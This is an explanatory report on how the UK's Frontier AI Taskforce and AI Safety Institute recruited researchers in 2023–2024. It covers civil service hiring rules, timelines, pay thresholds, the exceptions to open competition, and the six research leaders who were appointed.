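# How the UK government hired a frontier AI research team, 2023–2024

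## The Taskforce, its deadline and ordinary civil service hiring

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a unit of the British government that hired researchers to test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for danger. A handful of companies build such models, and in 2023 these were chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The unit began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and was called the Frontier AI Taskforce for only about two months in the autumn of 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has always belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry that was only a few months old when the Taskforce began. DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher in June 2023, and by May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers.

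### What the Taskforce was for

The government first announced the Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and security strategy, and gave it £100 million on 24 April. The press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, describes a rather different body from the one the Taskforce became. Ministers wanted British public services and businesses to adopt foundation models (large general-purpose systems such as the one behind ChatGPT) and the country to have "sovereign" capability in them. The money was for infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. The plan included safety alongside growth and productivity.

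In May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak invited them to an AI safety summit that November and got each to agree that the Taskforce could test their newest models before release. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, as chair, reporting to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Safety research in the run-up to the summit was now a key focus for the Taskforce.

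When the unit took the name Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, Hogarth described its mission as assembling researchers who could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI", according to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Evaluating a model here means testing what it can do that might cause harm. A model that writes software well might also help someone attack a computer network, and one that is good at biology might help someone make a weapon.

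Hogarth's reason for doing this work inside government was that companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out the Taskforce's next stage, added that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because these need very sensitive knowledge. The paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research and sharing information. It also said that the institute was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for any company's decision to release a model.

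The change of remit meant the Taskforce needed different staff. Good officials and contractors can do much of the work of buying AI for hospitals and schools, but testing unreleased models requires people who have trained such models or studied them closely. Those people mostly worked for the companies whose models were to be tested, or in a few universities and non-profits. The promise of access made hiring them more urgent, because access is of little use to a department without people to do the testing.

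Money was not the first obstacle, since TIME put the institute's £100 million at around ten times the budget of its American counterpart. Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The UK government promised the new unit "the same agility and delegated authority" in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

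### One researcher among 1,500 civil servants

According to Hogarth's progress report, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants in June 2023, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join in April. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, had recruited Rajkumar, and Hogarth credits the "lone researcher" with influencing many of the government's early efforts on frontier AI safety.

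The report also quotes Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, who said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get the technology right. Hogarth's head count somewhat supports his claim, at least for this department.

The baseline calls for some caution because the chair supplied the count and the report then uses it to measure the chair's progress, without defining "frontier AI researcher". The count also leaves out other parts of government, such as Downing Street's data science team, which helped the Taskforce with computing infrastructure. Even so, DSIT was clearly short of expertise. It was about to ask for early access to the most advanced models in the world, and it had one person with a research background in them. A Secretary of State can recruit one promising PhD student, but hiring a whole team requires a process, and the civil service already had one.

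### How an ordinary hire works

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, turns that phrase into rules. The version in force in 2023 was the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018), which defines each part:

- **Merit** means that the job goes to the best available person, judged against criteria that the department has published.
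- **Fair** means that the panel assesses everyone objectively, impartially and consistently.
- **Open** means that the department advertises the job publicly and lets anyone apply.

An appointment is lawful only if it meets all three, unless the Commission permits an exception under the Act. The Institute for Government's *Civil service recruitment* explains that these exceptions are usually short-term.

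A hire starts when a manager needs someone and the department approves the vacancy. A panel of at least two people then takes charge. Before the job is advertised, the panel's chair must approve the role description, selection criteria, timetable and pay. The panel sifts the applications and usually interviews a shortlist. Since 2018 the civil service has assessed candidates using "success profiles", which cover behaviours, strengths, ability, experience and technical skill. (Markson (2026) reported in *Civil service recruitment* in July 2026 that the service plans to replace success profiles with a model that puts more weight on skills and expertise.) Finally, the panel ranks everyone it thinks could do the job, and the department must make its offer to the person at the top.

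Each department sets its own pay range for each of the seven grades below the Senior Civil Service, which run from administrative assistant up to Grade 6. In staff data from July 2024, DSIT (2024) listed a Grade 6 post in AI policy at £64,660 to £76,380. The job advertisement must state the total pay on offer. If the department wants to pay more than 20% above the advertised salary, it must first ask the Commission, which considers whether the higher figure would have attracted a better field of candidates.

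The government's *HMG Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2018) required departments to verify four things about each candidate: identity, nationality and right to work, employment history, and any unspent criminal convictions. Departments were to do this only after making a conditional offer, and new hires generally could not start work until the checks were complete. In exceptional cases, a department could let someone start once it had confirmed their identity and right to work, provided it recorded the risk and completed the remaining checks within three months. Jobs with regular access to secret material also need formal security vetting.

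These rules exist to stop ministers and managers from giving public jobs to their friends, but several of them make it harder to hire from AI companies. A department can invite a brilliant researcher to apply, but it cannot promise them the job, and if they come second in the ranking, it must make the offer to somebody else. If it lets one shortlisted candidate meet the people in charge, it must give the others the same chance. If the researcher's current employer responds with a large raise, the department can do little to match it.

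The Principles set no minimum length for a competition. They say that there is no single right process, that a selection need not include an interview, and that the advertising period should suit the job market. So a department could lawfully run a competition much faster than departments usually did.

### A hundred days against nineteen weeks

The best official figures for the usual speed of civil service hiring in this period are in *Civil service workforce* (2023), a study by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The National Audit Office surveyed the main departments on their hiring in about 2022 and found that it took an average of 100 calendar days from publishing the advertisement to finishing the basic checks. The quickest department took 84 days and the slowest 122. DSIT was too new to be included, but the National Audit Office has figures for the two ministries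 that supplied much of its staff. The former culture and digital department took 88 days and the former business department took 113.

Security vetting came on top of that. Only five departments could supply usable figures, and their averages were 52 days for a Counter Terrorist Check, 59 for a Security Check and 171 for Developed Vetting, the highest of the three levels.

The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, 136 days after the announcement of the chair, or a little over 19 weeks. Suppose that DSIT had published a job advertisement on the very day of that announcement and then moved at the average speed:

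| Checks the job requires | Average days from advertisement | Date complete |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 100 | 26 September 2023 |
| Basic checks and Counter Terrorist Check | 152 | 17 November 2023 |
| Basic checks and Security Check | 159 | 24 November 2023 |
| Basic checks and Developed Vetting | 271 | 15 March 2024 |

This estimate is rough because it adds averages from different groups of departments and assumes that vetting starts only when the basic checks end, which was normally but not always the case. Some departments let people start work before their vetting is complete. But the 100 days exclude the time a department spends approving a vacancy before advertising it, and any notice the successful candidate has to work. Even on the most favourable assumptions, a researcher hired in the ordinary way would have had about five weeks in the job before the summit, and one who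 had to be vetted before starting would have missed it.

More recent figures are much shorter but not comparable with these, because the government changed the definition of "time to hire" in 2024. It now covers only the period from the advertisement's closing date to the offer, according to *Civil Service workforce*, the UK government's reply to a committee of MPs that had found civil service recruitment too slow. On this measure, departmental medians for grades up to Grade 6 ranged from 25 to 69 days in spring 2024, as a minister reported in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Servants* (2024). The new measure excludes all of the checks and the weeks when the advertisement is open, so the shorter times are little evidence that hiring got faster.

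AI researchers were used to much faster hiring. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), an account of its later work with AISI, reports that going from application to onboarding in their field normally takes one week. The Commission does not give a source for the figure, which sounds fast even for a start-up, since most people have a job to leave first. But even if the true figure were a month, the ordinary civil service hire would still take more than three times as long, and a candidate with several offers could have accepted another one before the panel had finished its interviews.

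### A start-up under the same rules

The government kept the Taskforce inside the civil service, although a separate body with its own rules on hiring and pay would have been one way around ordinary civil service hiring. Hogarth called the unit "a start-up inside government", and the background note to the same progress report adds that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government".

According to the note, the Taskforce was functionally part of DSIT. The department's Permanent Secretary, its most senior official, was accountable for the money, and its ministers answered to Parliament. The Treasury controlled the Taskforce's spending as it did the rest of the department's. New recruits came under DSIT's ordinary policy on conflicts of interest, which matters for people arriving from AI companies. When they left, they would come under the standard business appointment rules, which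 can delay or restrict the jobs that officials take after government and so could affect researchers who hoped to return to a frontier lab in a year or two.

Ministers can let a chair make decisions quickly without releasing the chair from employment law or Treasury control, so this can be reconciled with the "delegated authority" of the June announcement, though it looks like a retreat and may have been one. The Taskforce had strong political backing and a large budget, but no exemption from the rules. To move faster or pay more, it had to use existing provisions or persuade the Commission or the Treasury to agree to something new.

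Hogarth and the DSIT officials therefore had four tasks. They had to find researchers who were good enough and might accept, in a field where almost nobody was looking for a government job. They had to appoint them lawfully in far less than 100 days. They had to pay them enough to make the move bearable, using a pay scale designed without AI companies in mind. And they had to keep them after the summit, when the companies would try to recruit them again.

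## Finding researchers and persuading research leaders to join

Hogarth began recruiting on 18 June 2023, the day the government announced his appointment. In a Twitter thread and an article for The Times, he asked AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to tell him how they could help. ojorgensen (2023), in *UK Foundation Model Task Force*, copied the appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum the same morning, with a link to the Taskforce's online form. The forum's users discuss how to do the most good, and many of them regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

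### From an online form to job adverts

The form was an expression of interest, which lets people offer their services before there is a particular job to apply for. Applicants had to explain which technical projects the government most needed to do in the next few months to advance AI safety, and what they wanted to do to drive them forward. The Taskforce mainly wanted people who had tested or trained large language models or studied their effects on society, though it was open to other ideas.

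Hogarth's form was closer to a request for a research plan than to an ordinary civil service application, and only someone who already knew what AI safety research lacked could fill it in well. The answers were probably useful in themselves, because the Taskforce had a budget and a deadline but no research programme.

The people behind the Taskforce knew where to find likely applicants. On 18 June, Matt Clifford, who became the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit, posted a new link to the form in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Clifford had helped to design the Taskforce that spring and was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies, according to TIME. Hogarth twice asked researchers to apply in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, published in September. A reader reposted the report on LessWrong, a related forum where people had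 argued about the dangers of AI for years.

Hundreds of people had applied by 7 September, according to a government announcement carried by BusinessCloud. Five days later, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the Taskforce had ten people "with real frontier expertise", from PhD level to professors (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Even if all ten had come through the form, which seems unlikely, that would be at most one for every twenty applicants. The appeal was cheap and drew many applicants, but only a few of them can have been people the Taskforce could put to work at once.

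In October the Taskforce also advertised on LinkedIn for senior research engineers and senior software engineers. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes from both adverts. Research engineers needed "excellent knowledge" of training, adapting or evaluating the newest AI systems. Software engineers needed substantial experience of building secure, scalable systems, so a good programmer with no AI research experience had a chance of being hired.

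By January 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had 20 or more roles to fill, and its list of vacancies covered ten kinds of job. It wanted people to lead its teams on cyber misuse, loss of control and safeguards, as well as a head of engineering, a chief information security officer and user interface designers. Applicants for all of these went through Civil Service Jobs, the government's recruitment website, so the institute's hiring was now much closer to the usual process. It kept the expression of interest for people who were unsure where they fitted in. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* shows that its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, was still using one in 2026.

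On 20 May 2024 Michelle Donelan announced that AISI would open an office in San Francisco that summer, with a Research Director leading its first team of technical staff. The press release, which appears in SystemTek's *UK Government’s trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors* (2024), listed among its reasons access to the Bay Area's "wealth of tech talent" and closer contact with the AI companies and the American government. Until then AISI had mostly asked researchers to come to London, which was difficult for people with families and houses in California. An office near OpenAI and Anthropic would remove that obstacle, but it would also make it easier for the companies to hire people back.

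### Personal networks

Adverts and forms were only part of the effort. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, the third progress report, recalled that he and Nitarshan Rajkumar were doing the first hiring themselves in July 2023. Both had useful contacts. Rajkumar had come from a PhD in the field, and Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies. By September Hogarth could say that the team had experience from five organisations, which he named in the first progress report:

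- Google DeepMind, which is based in London
- Microsoft
- Redwood Research, a non-profit that does AI safety research
- The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley

Three of the five specialise in making AI safe, and two of those, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, were also named in the same report as organisations the Taskforce would work with. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. In its first summer, then, the Taskforce drew heavily on a small community of researchers who were already worried about the problem it had to solve.

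Some people in that community recruited for the Frontier AI Taskforce without being asked. After a trip to the Bay Area in the autumn, Hogarth wrote in the Taskforce's second progress report that he had found supporters he had not known about. AI researchers had been telling their contacts to join, and others had been "spending their goodwill" with company leaders to promote the Taskforce's work. Such conversations can matter to someone considering a move. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for AISI that December, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had asked a lot of people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

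A recommendation from a trusted colleague is fast and gives both sides information that an advert does not. The candidate learns whether the new unit is serious, and the unit learns whether the candidate is any good, which a panel of generalist civil servants would struggle to judge. The Taskforce had 19 weeks between Hogarth's appointment and the summit, and it probably could not have managed without such recommendations.

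But people tend to recommend people like themselves. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out to Hogarth that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civic society. She also suspected that he was building "a single-discipline task force". Hogarth replied that the unit was only 11 weeks old, that it was connecting AI researchers with national security experts for the first time, and that start-ups that try to do everything at once tend to achieve nothing. *AI safety on whose terms* (2023), an article in the journal Science, named the Taskforce and argued more broadly that the prevailing technical approach to AI safety was inadequate without studying how people and institutions use the technology.

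Hogarth's defence was reasonable for a team with a deadline seven weeks away, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a unit's first ten researchers influence whom it hires next and what it thinks worth testing. The Taskforce made some effort to recruit more widely. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit concerned with how the public can govern new technology, agreed to join on secondment to work on tests of social effects. By 2026 the institute drew its staff from British intelligence agencies as well as from academia and technology companies, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

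The Taskforce also partnered with outside organisations for expertise it had no time to hire. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, agreed to help it assess risks before the summit. Heidy Khlaaf did the work at Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. She had led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing software. The Taskforce had 11 such partners by the end of October, and AISI had more than 20 by February. These partnerships gave the unit access to specialists within weeks, but the specialists still worked for other organisations.

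### What the Taskforce offered besides pay

"We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", Hogarth wrote in the second progress report. He had told the Lords committee that companies were offering candidates ten times as much to stay in the private sector. Hogarth thought researchers also valued the prestige of the leading AI companies and the chance to learn there. Those who left could expect to lose access to the newest models and run smaller experiments, and might find it hard to return to frontier research.

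The mission to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier AI attracted people who thought companies should not be the only judges of their own products. Jade Leung, who left OpenAI to join in October 2023, said in *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024) that decisions about AI needed a public body outside the companies, "genuinely representing people". According to News Times, Xander Davies, who leads a team that simulates attacks on AI systems, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

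Irving also had a more personal reason to join. Safety research inside a company makes AI safer, but it also helps the company build more powerful AI sooner. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". It was a relief to do work he was confident was good overall, and a company would find that hard to match with a higher salary.

To make the work itself attractive, Hogarth promised researchers the same resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. In the first progress report, he told them that these companies had committed to giving the Taskforce "deep model access". This was an overstatement. TIME later reported that when Sunak announced "early or priority access" in June 2023, his officials had not worked out what the phrase meant. The officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained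 AI system, which would have allowed a much closer examination than typing in questions, but the companies refused. The government dropped the request once it realised that it could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface.

In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), Hogarth would not say what access, if any, the government had secured. At the end of October he wrote that he was still working with the companies to secure it, and in February 2024 he announced that testing before release had begun. The researchers who joined in the summer of 2023 were therefore relying on a promise of access, without knowing how much they would get.

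The prospect of more computing power could also help the Taskforce to recruit researchers. Downing Street's data science team helped the researchers to get started, and the Taskforce supported plans for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that would have thousands of the specialised chips that AI research requires. Hogarth expected it to be among the most powerful in Europe. The university had not yet built it in October 2023, however, so researchers could not use it for experiments before the summit.

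Hogarth could deliver influence sooner than any other part of his offer. He reported to the Prime Minister, and he told applicants that the weeks before the summit were "a critical moment to influence AI Safety". The research team would open the event with ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress, before an audience that included ministers and the heads of AI companies. Few researchers at a company could expect to do that within months of taking a job. Influence still came quickly after the Bletchley summit. In a later essay, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalled that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises companies made at the second summit in May 2024.

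Hogarth gave two different accounts of how hard it was to recruit researchers. In the TIME interview, published in September 2023, he said that neither budget nor competition from big technology companies had been a barrier, because "a community of researchers" had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. A few days later he told the Lords committee that these were some of the hardest people in the world to hire. By the end of October he was describing persuading leading researchers to join as "the hardest challenge we have faced in building the Taskforce".

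Hogarth may have been more upbeat with a journalist than with Parliament. But the accounts are compatible if the first recruits had been waiting for an invitation, and the Taskforce then had to persuade people who were content where they were. The most senior of those had the most to give up. Hogarth could at least point to his own sacrifice. He took the chair without pay, on top of his day job, and sold valuable stakes in AI companies to avoid a conflict of interest. He told the peers that there was "some definite lunacy" in this.

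### Ollie Ilott and the civil service team

The researchers needed an organisation to support them, so Hogarth recruited Ollie Ilott from Downing Street to build it as the Taskforce's director. Ilott's career had been almost entirely different from the researchers'. According to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, he had been a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank, before working on Brexit in the civil service from 2017 to 2020. He then ran the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and went on to lead the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office.

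In the first progress report, Hogarth praised Ilott's reputation for recruiting and shaping teams, and credited him with "General Groves" energy. Leslie Groves was the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, while Robert Oppenheimer led the scientists. The comparison fits the unit's division of labour, in which Hogarth set the direction and courted researchers, the research leaders decided on the science, and Ilott made the unit function as part of a government department.

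The ministerial statement *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023) described the research team as sitting alongside "a dedicated team of civil servants". Some of these civil servants came from other emergency units. According to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*, the Taskforce's head of safety had worked on the government's COVID-19 Taskforce and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees in British homes. Such officials knew how to set up a new unit quickly under DSIT and Treasury rules, which few machine learning researchers know how to do.

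The civil servants were also useful for carrying the researchers' findings to officials who could act on them. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said at the Lords hearing that a separate central group is good at bringing technical expertise into an organisation quickly but struggles to spread it to everyone else. Ilott, who came straight from the Prime Minister's office, was well placed to reach those officials, and Hogarth described building the civil service team as no less important than building the technical one. The arrangement also seems to have helped with recruitment, since Irving later listed the mixture of civil service, policy and machine learning staff among the pleasures of working at AISI.

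### Six research leaders

Hogarth announced six senior recruits to the research side between September 2023 and February 2024. Their terms varied a great deal:

| Leader | Came from | Announced | Terms | Position in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | 7 September 2023 | Research Director; kept his Oxford post | Research Director |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | 7 September 2023 | Consultative role before the summit | Had left after about six months |
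| Jade Leung | OpenAI | 30 October 2023 | Left OpenAI to join | Chief technology officer |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | 30 October 2023 | Still the head of her own organisation | Not in the leadership team |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | 5 February 2024 | Left DeepMind to join | Research Director, since April |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | 5 February 2024 | Research Director for societal impacts | Research Director |

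**Yarin Gal** was the first Research Director. He ran a machine learning group at Oxford and was known for his work on Bayesian deep learning, which concerns how AI systems can represent their own uncertainty (Christ Church, *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, 2023). He remained an associate professor throughout, which made it easier for him to accept the role. With Gal appointed, Hogarth could tell other researchers, less than three months after starting his own job, that a respected scientist was in charge of the science.

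**David Krueger**, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), had the narrower job of helping the Taskforce plan its research programme before the summit. In February 2024 Hogarth thanked him for "a brilliant six months" and said Krueger was returning to academic work and advocacy. He left earlier than his colleagues, but the September announcement had tied his role to the summit, and he stayed for some weeks after it. His later biography, CIFAR's *David Krueger*, describes him as a former Research Director of the institute, a more senior title than the government gave him in 2023.

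**Jade Leung** was the first research leader to come from a frontier company. At OpenAI she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. This covered regulation, international agreements and safety procedures for future models. Her doctoral thesis was also on AI governance. She brought the Taskforce knowledge of how a frontier company made decisions about safety, rather than experience of building models. According to Perrigo's profile for TIME, she took a large pay cut to become chief technology officer in October 2023. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which is the better source for the dates, shows that she joined that October and that AISI announced her appointment as chief technology officer the following May. Her duties included staffing the institute, so she did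 much of the later hiring.

**Rumman Chowdhury**'s appointment was the least successful. She had led a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, and in the summer of 2023 she had helped to run the largest public event at which volunteers tried to make AI models misbehave. She was to develop the Taskforce's work on the effects of AI on society, the area in which Baroness Harding had found the Taskforce weak. Fourteen weeks later Hogarth reported an agreement to "find other ways of collaborating", in part so that she could concentrate on her other projects. He did not give the other reasons. It is also unclear how far the two sides had agreed on the job at the start. In October Hogarth had written that Chowdhury would be "working with the Taskforce", but in February he said he had announced her as a Research Director.

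**Chris Summerfield**, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined as Research Director and took over the work on societal impacts. He had begun working with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. His background made the leadership a little less uniform, although he was not the ethicist Harding had wanted.

**Geoffrey Irving** was the recruit who mattered most to Hogarth. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was best known for "debate", a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too difficult to check directly. While Hogarth and Rajkumar were hiring in July 2023, one potential recruit said they might get some good people but doubted that they would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth told this story in the February 2024 report that announced Irving's appointment.

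The remark shows why the Taskforce found it hard to recruit. Good researchers want to work with better ones, so a new team with no famous members struggles to attract them, and each refusal makes the next more likely. A promise of money or computing power does not solve this, but hiring the right person can. Hogarth used Irving's name at once, inviting readers of the same report who would love to work with "Chris, Geoffrey, Jade and Yarin" to apply for the vacancies it listed.

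Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the institute but officially started in April 2024. In between, he travelled with his family, wandered around London and worked on a mathematical project. AISI announced him in February, midway through this break. Hogarth accurately wrote that Irving "is joining", but anyone who took the February report as a description of the team at work would have counted a Research Director who had not yet started. The delay mattered more because people measured the unit's progress in weeks. If he had left in June 2023 and taken the same break, he would have started in October, just before the summit.

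The timing of Irving's decision may also owe something to Sunak's announcement in late October 2023 that the Taskforce's work would continue in a permanent institute. A unit with a November deadline suits someone who can take a few months away from a university, but it is a poor reason to give up a senior post at a leading company. Irving did not mention this among his reasons. He did describe a meeting, while he was deciding, at which he asked what he would work on if others were already covering evaluations. Somebody asked him what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. After he arrived he spent much of his time on one of AISI's newer subjects, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. AISI let him design much of his own job, which is a good way to recruit people who already like the jobs they have.

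He also had to get over a belief that probably put off other people at the companies. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that he was largely giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he thought most of the important research needed the access and scale that only a developer could provide. He later called this "a bad take" and said that he had underestimated how much independent researchers could do. (He announced in 2026 that he was leaving AISI for family reasons, to start a research non-profit in the Bay Area.)

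### Professors or people from companies

The professors were quicker to bring in. Gal and Krueger were both in place within 12 weeks of Hogarth's appointment, since neither had to resign from anything, while Irving started almost ten months after it. But resigning did not always cause a long delay. Leung left OpenAI and was at the Taskforce before the summit, and Irving could presumably have started sooner if he had not wanted a break.

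Leaders who keep another job are likely to be less committed. Three of the four leaders announced in 2023, Gal, Krueger and Chowdhury, kept another post, and of those three only Gal was still in the leadership the following May. Leung, who had given up her job, had by then risen to chief technology officer. This is a tiny sample, and Krueger's role was always temporary. Still, someone with a laboratory or a company to run can leave easily, and will have other demands on their time when the work becomes hard. A part-time director is also less able to manage a growing staff from day to day.

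It is harder to say which kind of leader attracted more recruits. A professor brings academic standing and former students who might be recruited, while someone from a frontier company shows colleagues there that the move is possible. Irving wrote that people often asked him why he had joined, frequently because they were considering it themselves. Neither he nor Hogarth said how many then did. One sign that hiring from the companies would not antagonise them was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly welcomed the new institute. Hogarth quoted him in the same report that announced the hiring of Google DeepMind's safety researcher.

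The Taskforce recruited people in roughly the right order for a unit in its position. Professors could start at once and lend their reputations to an organisation with no track record, and full-time leaders joined as it built one and its future became more secure. Its mistake was being vague in public about what some of these people had agreed to do. If Hogarth had stated each person's hours and expected end date along with their name, Krueger's departure would have looked like the planned end of a short job. Hogarth might also have found out before the announcement whether Chowdhury had time for another job.

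## Appointing people without a full open competition

Once a researcher had agreed to join, DSIT still had to appoint them lawfully. An average open competition would have taken up most of the time before the summit. But the law that requires open competition also lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions. Under an exception, a department can choose someone without ranking them against every other applicant. It usually appoints them for a fixed term or on secondment. Someone on secondment works for the government but remains employed by another organisation.

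### The law on exceptions

Section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires open competition for people who join the civil service from outside. It does not cover heads of diplomatic missions, special advisers to ministers or people appointed under an exception in the Commission's Recruitment Principles. An exception covers only the one appointment. Someone who joins under it still counts as an outsider when they apply for another civil service job, so a department cannot normally bring in a researcher this way and then make the job permanent.

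Under section 12 of the Act, the Commission may create an exception only if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if departments need it to take part in a government employment scheme. It can exempt particular appointments or "descriptions of appointments", and it can leave some of the decisions to departments.

The Principles contain ten exceptions, three of which could plausibly cover an AI researcher. In its annual report for 2024–25, the Civil Service Commission (2025) reports how many requests it received under each one, but these figures include only the cases that needed its approval.

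| Exception | When a department may use it | Requests in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Temporary appointments | The need is so urgent, or the job so short, that a full competition would be impracticable or disproportionate | 180 |
| 3: Secondments | The person comes on secondment from outside the civil service | 227 |
| 4: Highly specialist skills | The civil service lacks the skills, and a full competition is unlikely to find someone in time | 5 |

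Departments hardly use Exception 4, although it looks as if it was written for AI researchers. In the summer of 2024, DSIT asked to appoint a director general under Exception 4, but the Commission approved the appointment under Exception 1 because the role was temporary, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. Exception 1 is probably also easier to justify. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) pointed out that it does not require the person to have any special skill. A unit with a summit in November could argue that its need was urgent without having to prove that no existing civil servant could do the work.

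A department can approve any of these three exceptions itself for up to two years, provided that both the grade and the salary are below Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service. The Commission must approve the appointment in advance if the department wants to:

- appoint someone at Pay Band 2 or above, or at any grade on a salary that reaches the Pay Band 2 minimum
- extend or change an appointment that the Commission approved at that level
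- use a second exception for the same person within 12 months
- employ someone under exceptions for more than two years

A secondee's salary counts no matter who pays it, so DSIT could not avoid needing the Commission's approval by borrowing a well-paid researcher whose company kept paying them. If a department appoints someone without the approval it needs, the Commission can make the appointment lawful afterwards, but the department has still breached the Principles.

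### When pay brings in the Commission

Pay Band 2 is normally the grade of a director, who runs a large part of a department. Because the rule covers salary as well as grade, a well-paid research engineer who manages nobody can need the same approval as a director.

The *SCS pay 2024 Practitioner Guide* (2024) gives the Pay Band 2 minimum as £97,000 in 2023–24 and £98,000 from 1 April 2024. The Principles give £88,000, the March 2018 figure. The Commission applies the threshold in proportion to hours, so from April 2024 it was £78,400 for someone working four days a week.

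AISI pays its technical staff a base salary for their grade plus a technical talent allowance, and it is less obvious whether the allowance counts as salary. In 2024 it advertised for a senior research scientist at £105,000 to £135,000, of which only £54,710 was base salary. If the allowance did not count, DSIT could approve the appointment itself. If it did, DSIT needed the Commission's approval even at the bottom of the range.

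The Principles do not define "salary". Their rules on job adverts list salary, bonus and allowances as separate parts of "total remuneration", which slightly favours reading "salary" as excluding the allowance. The Treasury's *Senior Pay Guidance 2023* (2023) is clearer. It requires a Treasury minister to approve any new appointment with "total remuneration" of £150,000 or more.

In practice, the Civil Service Commission seems to count the allowance towards the pay threshold. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, a list of appointments from 2025, includes AISI research engineers and software engineers. Yet the highest base salary in DSIT's June 2024 advert, *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)*, was £68,770. These people can only have reached the threshold because of their allowances, unless DSIT was grading ordinary engineers as directors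 or had raised base pay by more than 40% in a year. DSIT and the Commission may have read the rule differently in 2023.

If allowances count, raising pay to compete with AI companies also slows hiring, because more appointments need outside approval. DSIT's *UX Engineer*, an advert for someone to design AISI's software interfaces, for example, offered £85,000 to £115,000. DSIT could have appointed a candidate at the bottom of that range on its own authority, but would have needed the Commission's approval for one at the top.

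### How the first researchers probably joined

The government has published little about which exceptions it used in 2023. Michelle Donelan and DSIT's Permanent Secretary, Sarah Munby, answered MPs' questions about the Taskforce's staff that December. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), does not give the legal basis for the appointments.

Some of the appointments can be matched to a likely exception. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang agreed to join on secondment, which would come under Exception 3. Yarin Gal kept his post at Oxford, which would also fit a secondment, although he could have had a part-time temporary appointment.

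The speed of the hiring also makes it likely that many of Hogarth's first ten researchers joined without an open competition. He had all ten by 12 September, 86 days after his own appointment. Even the fastest department in the National Audit Office's survey took almost that long, on average, to complete an open competition.

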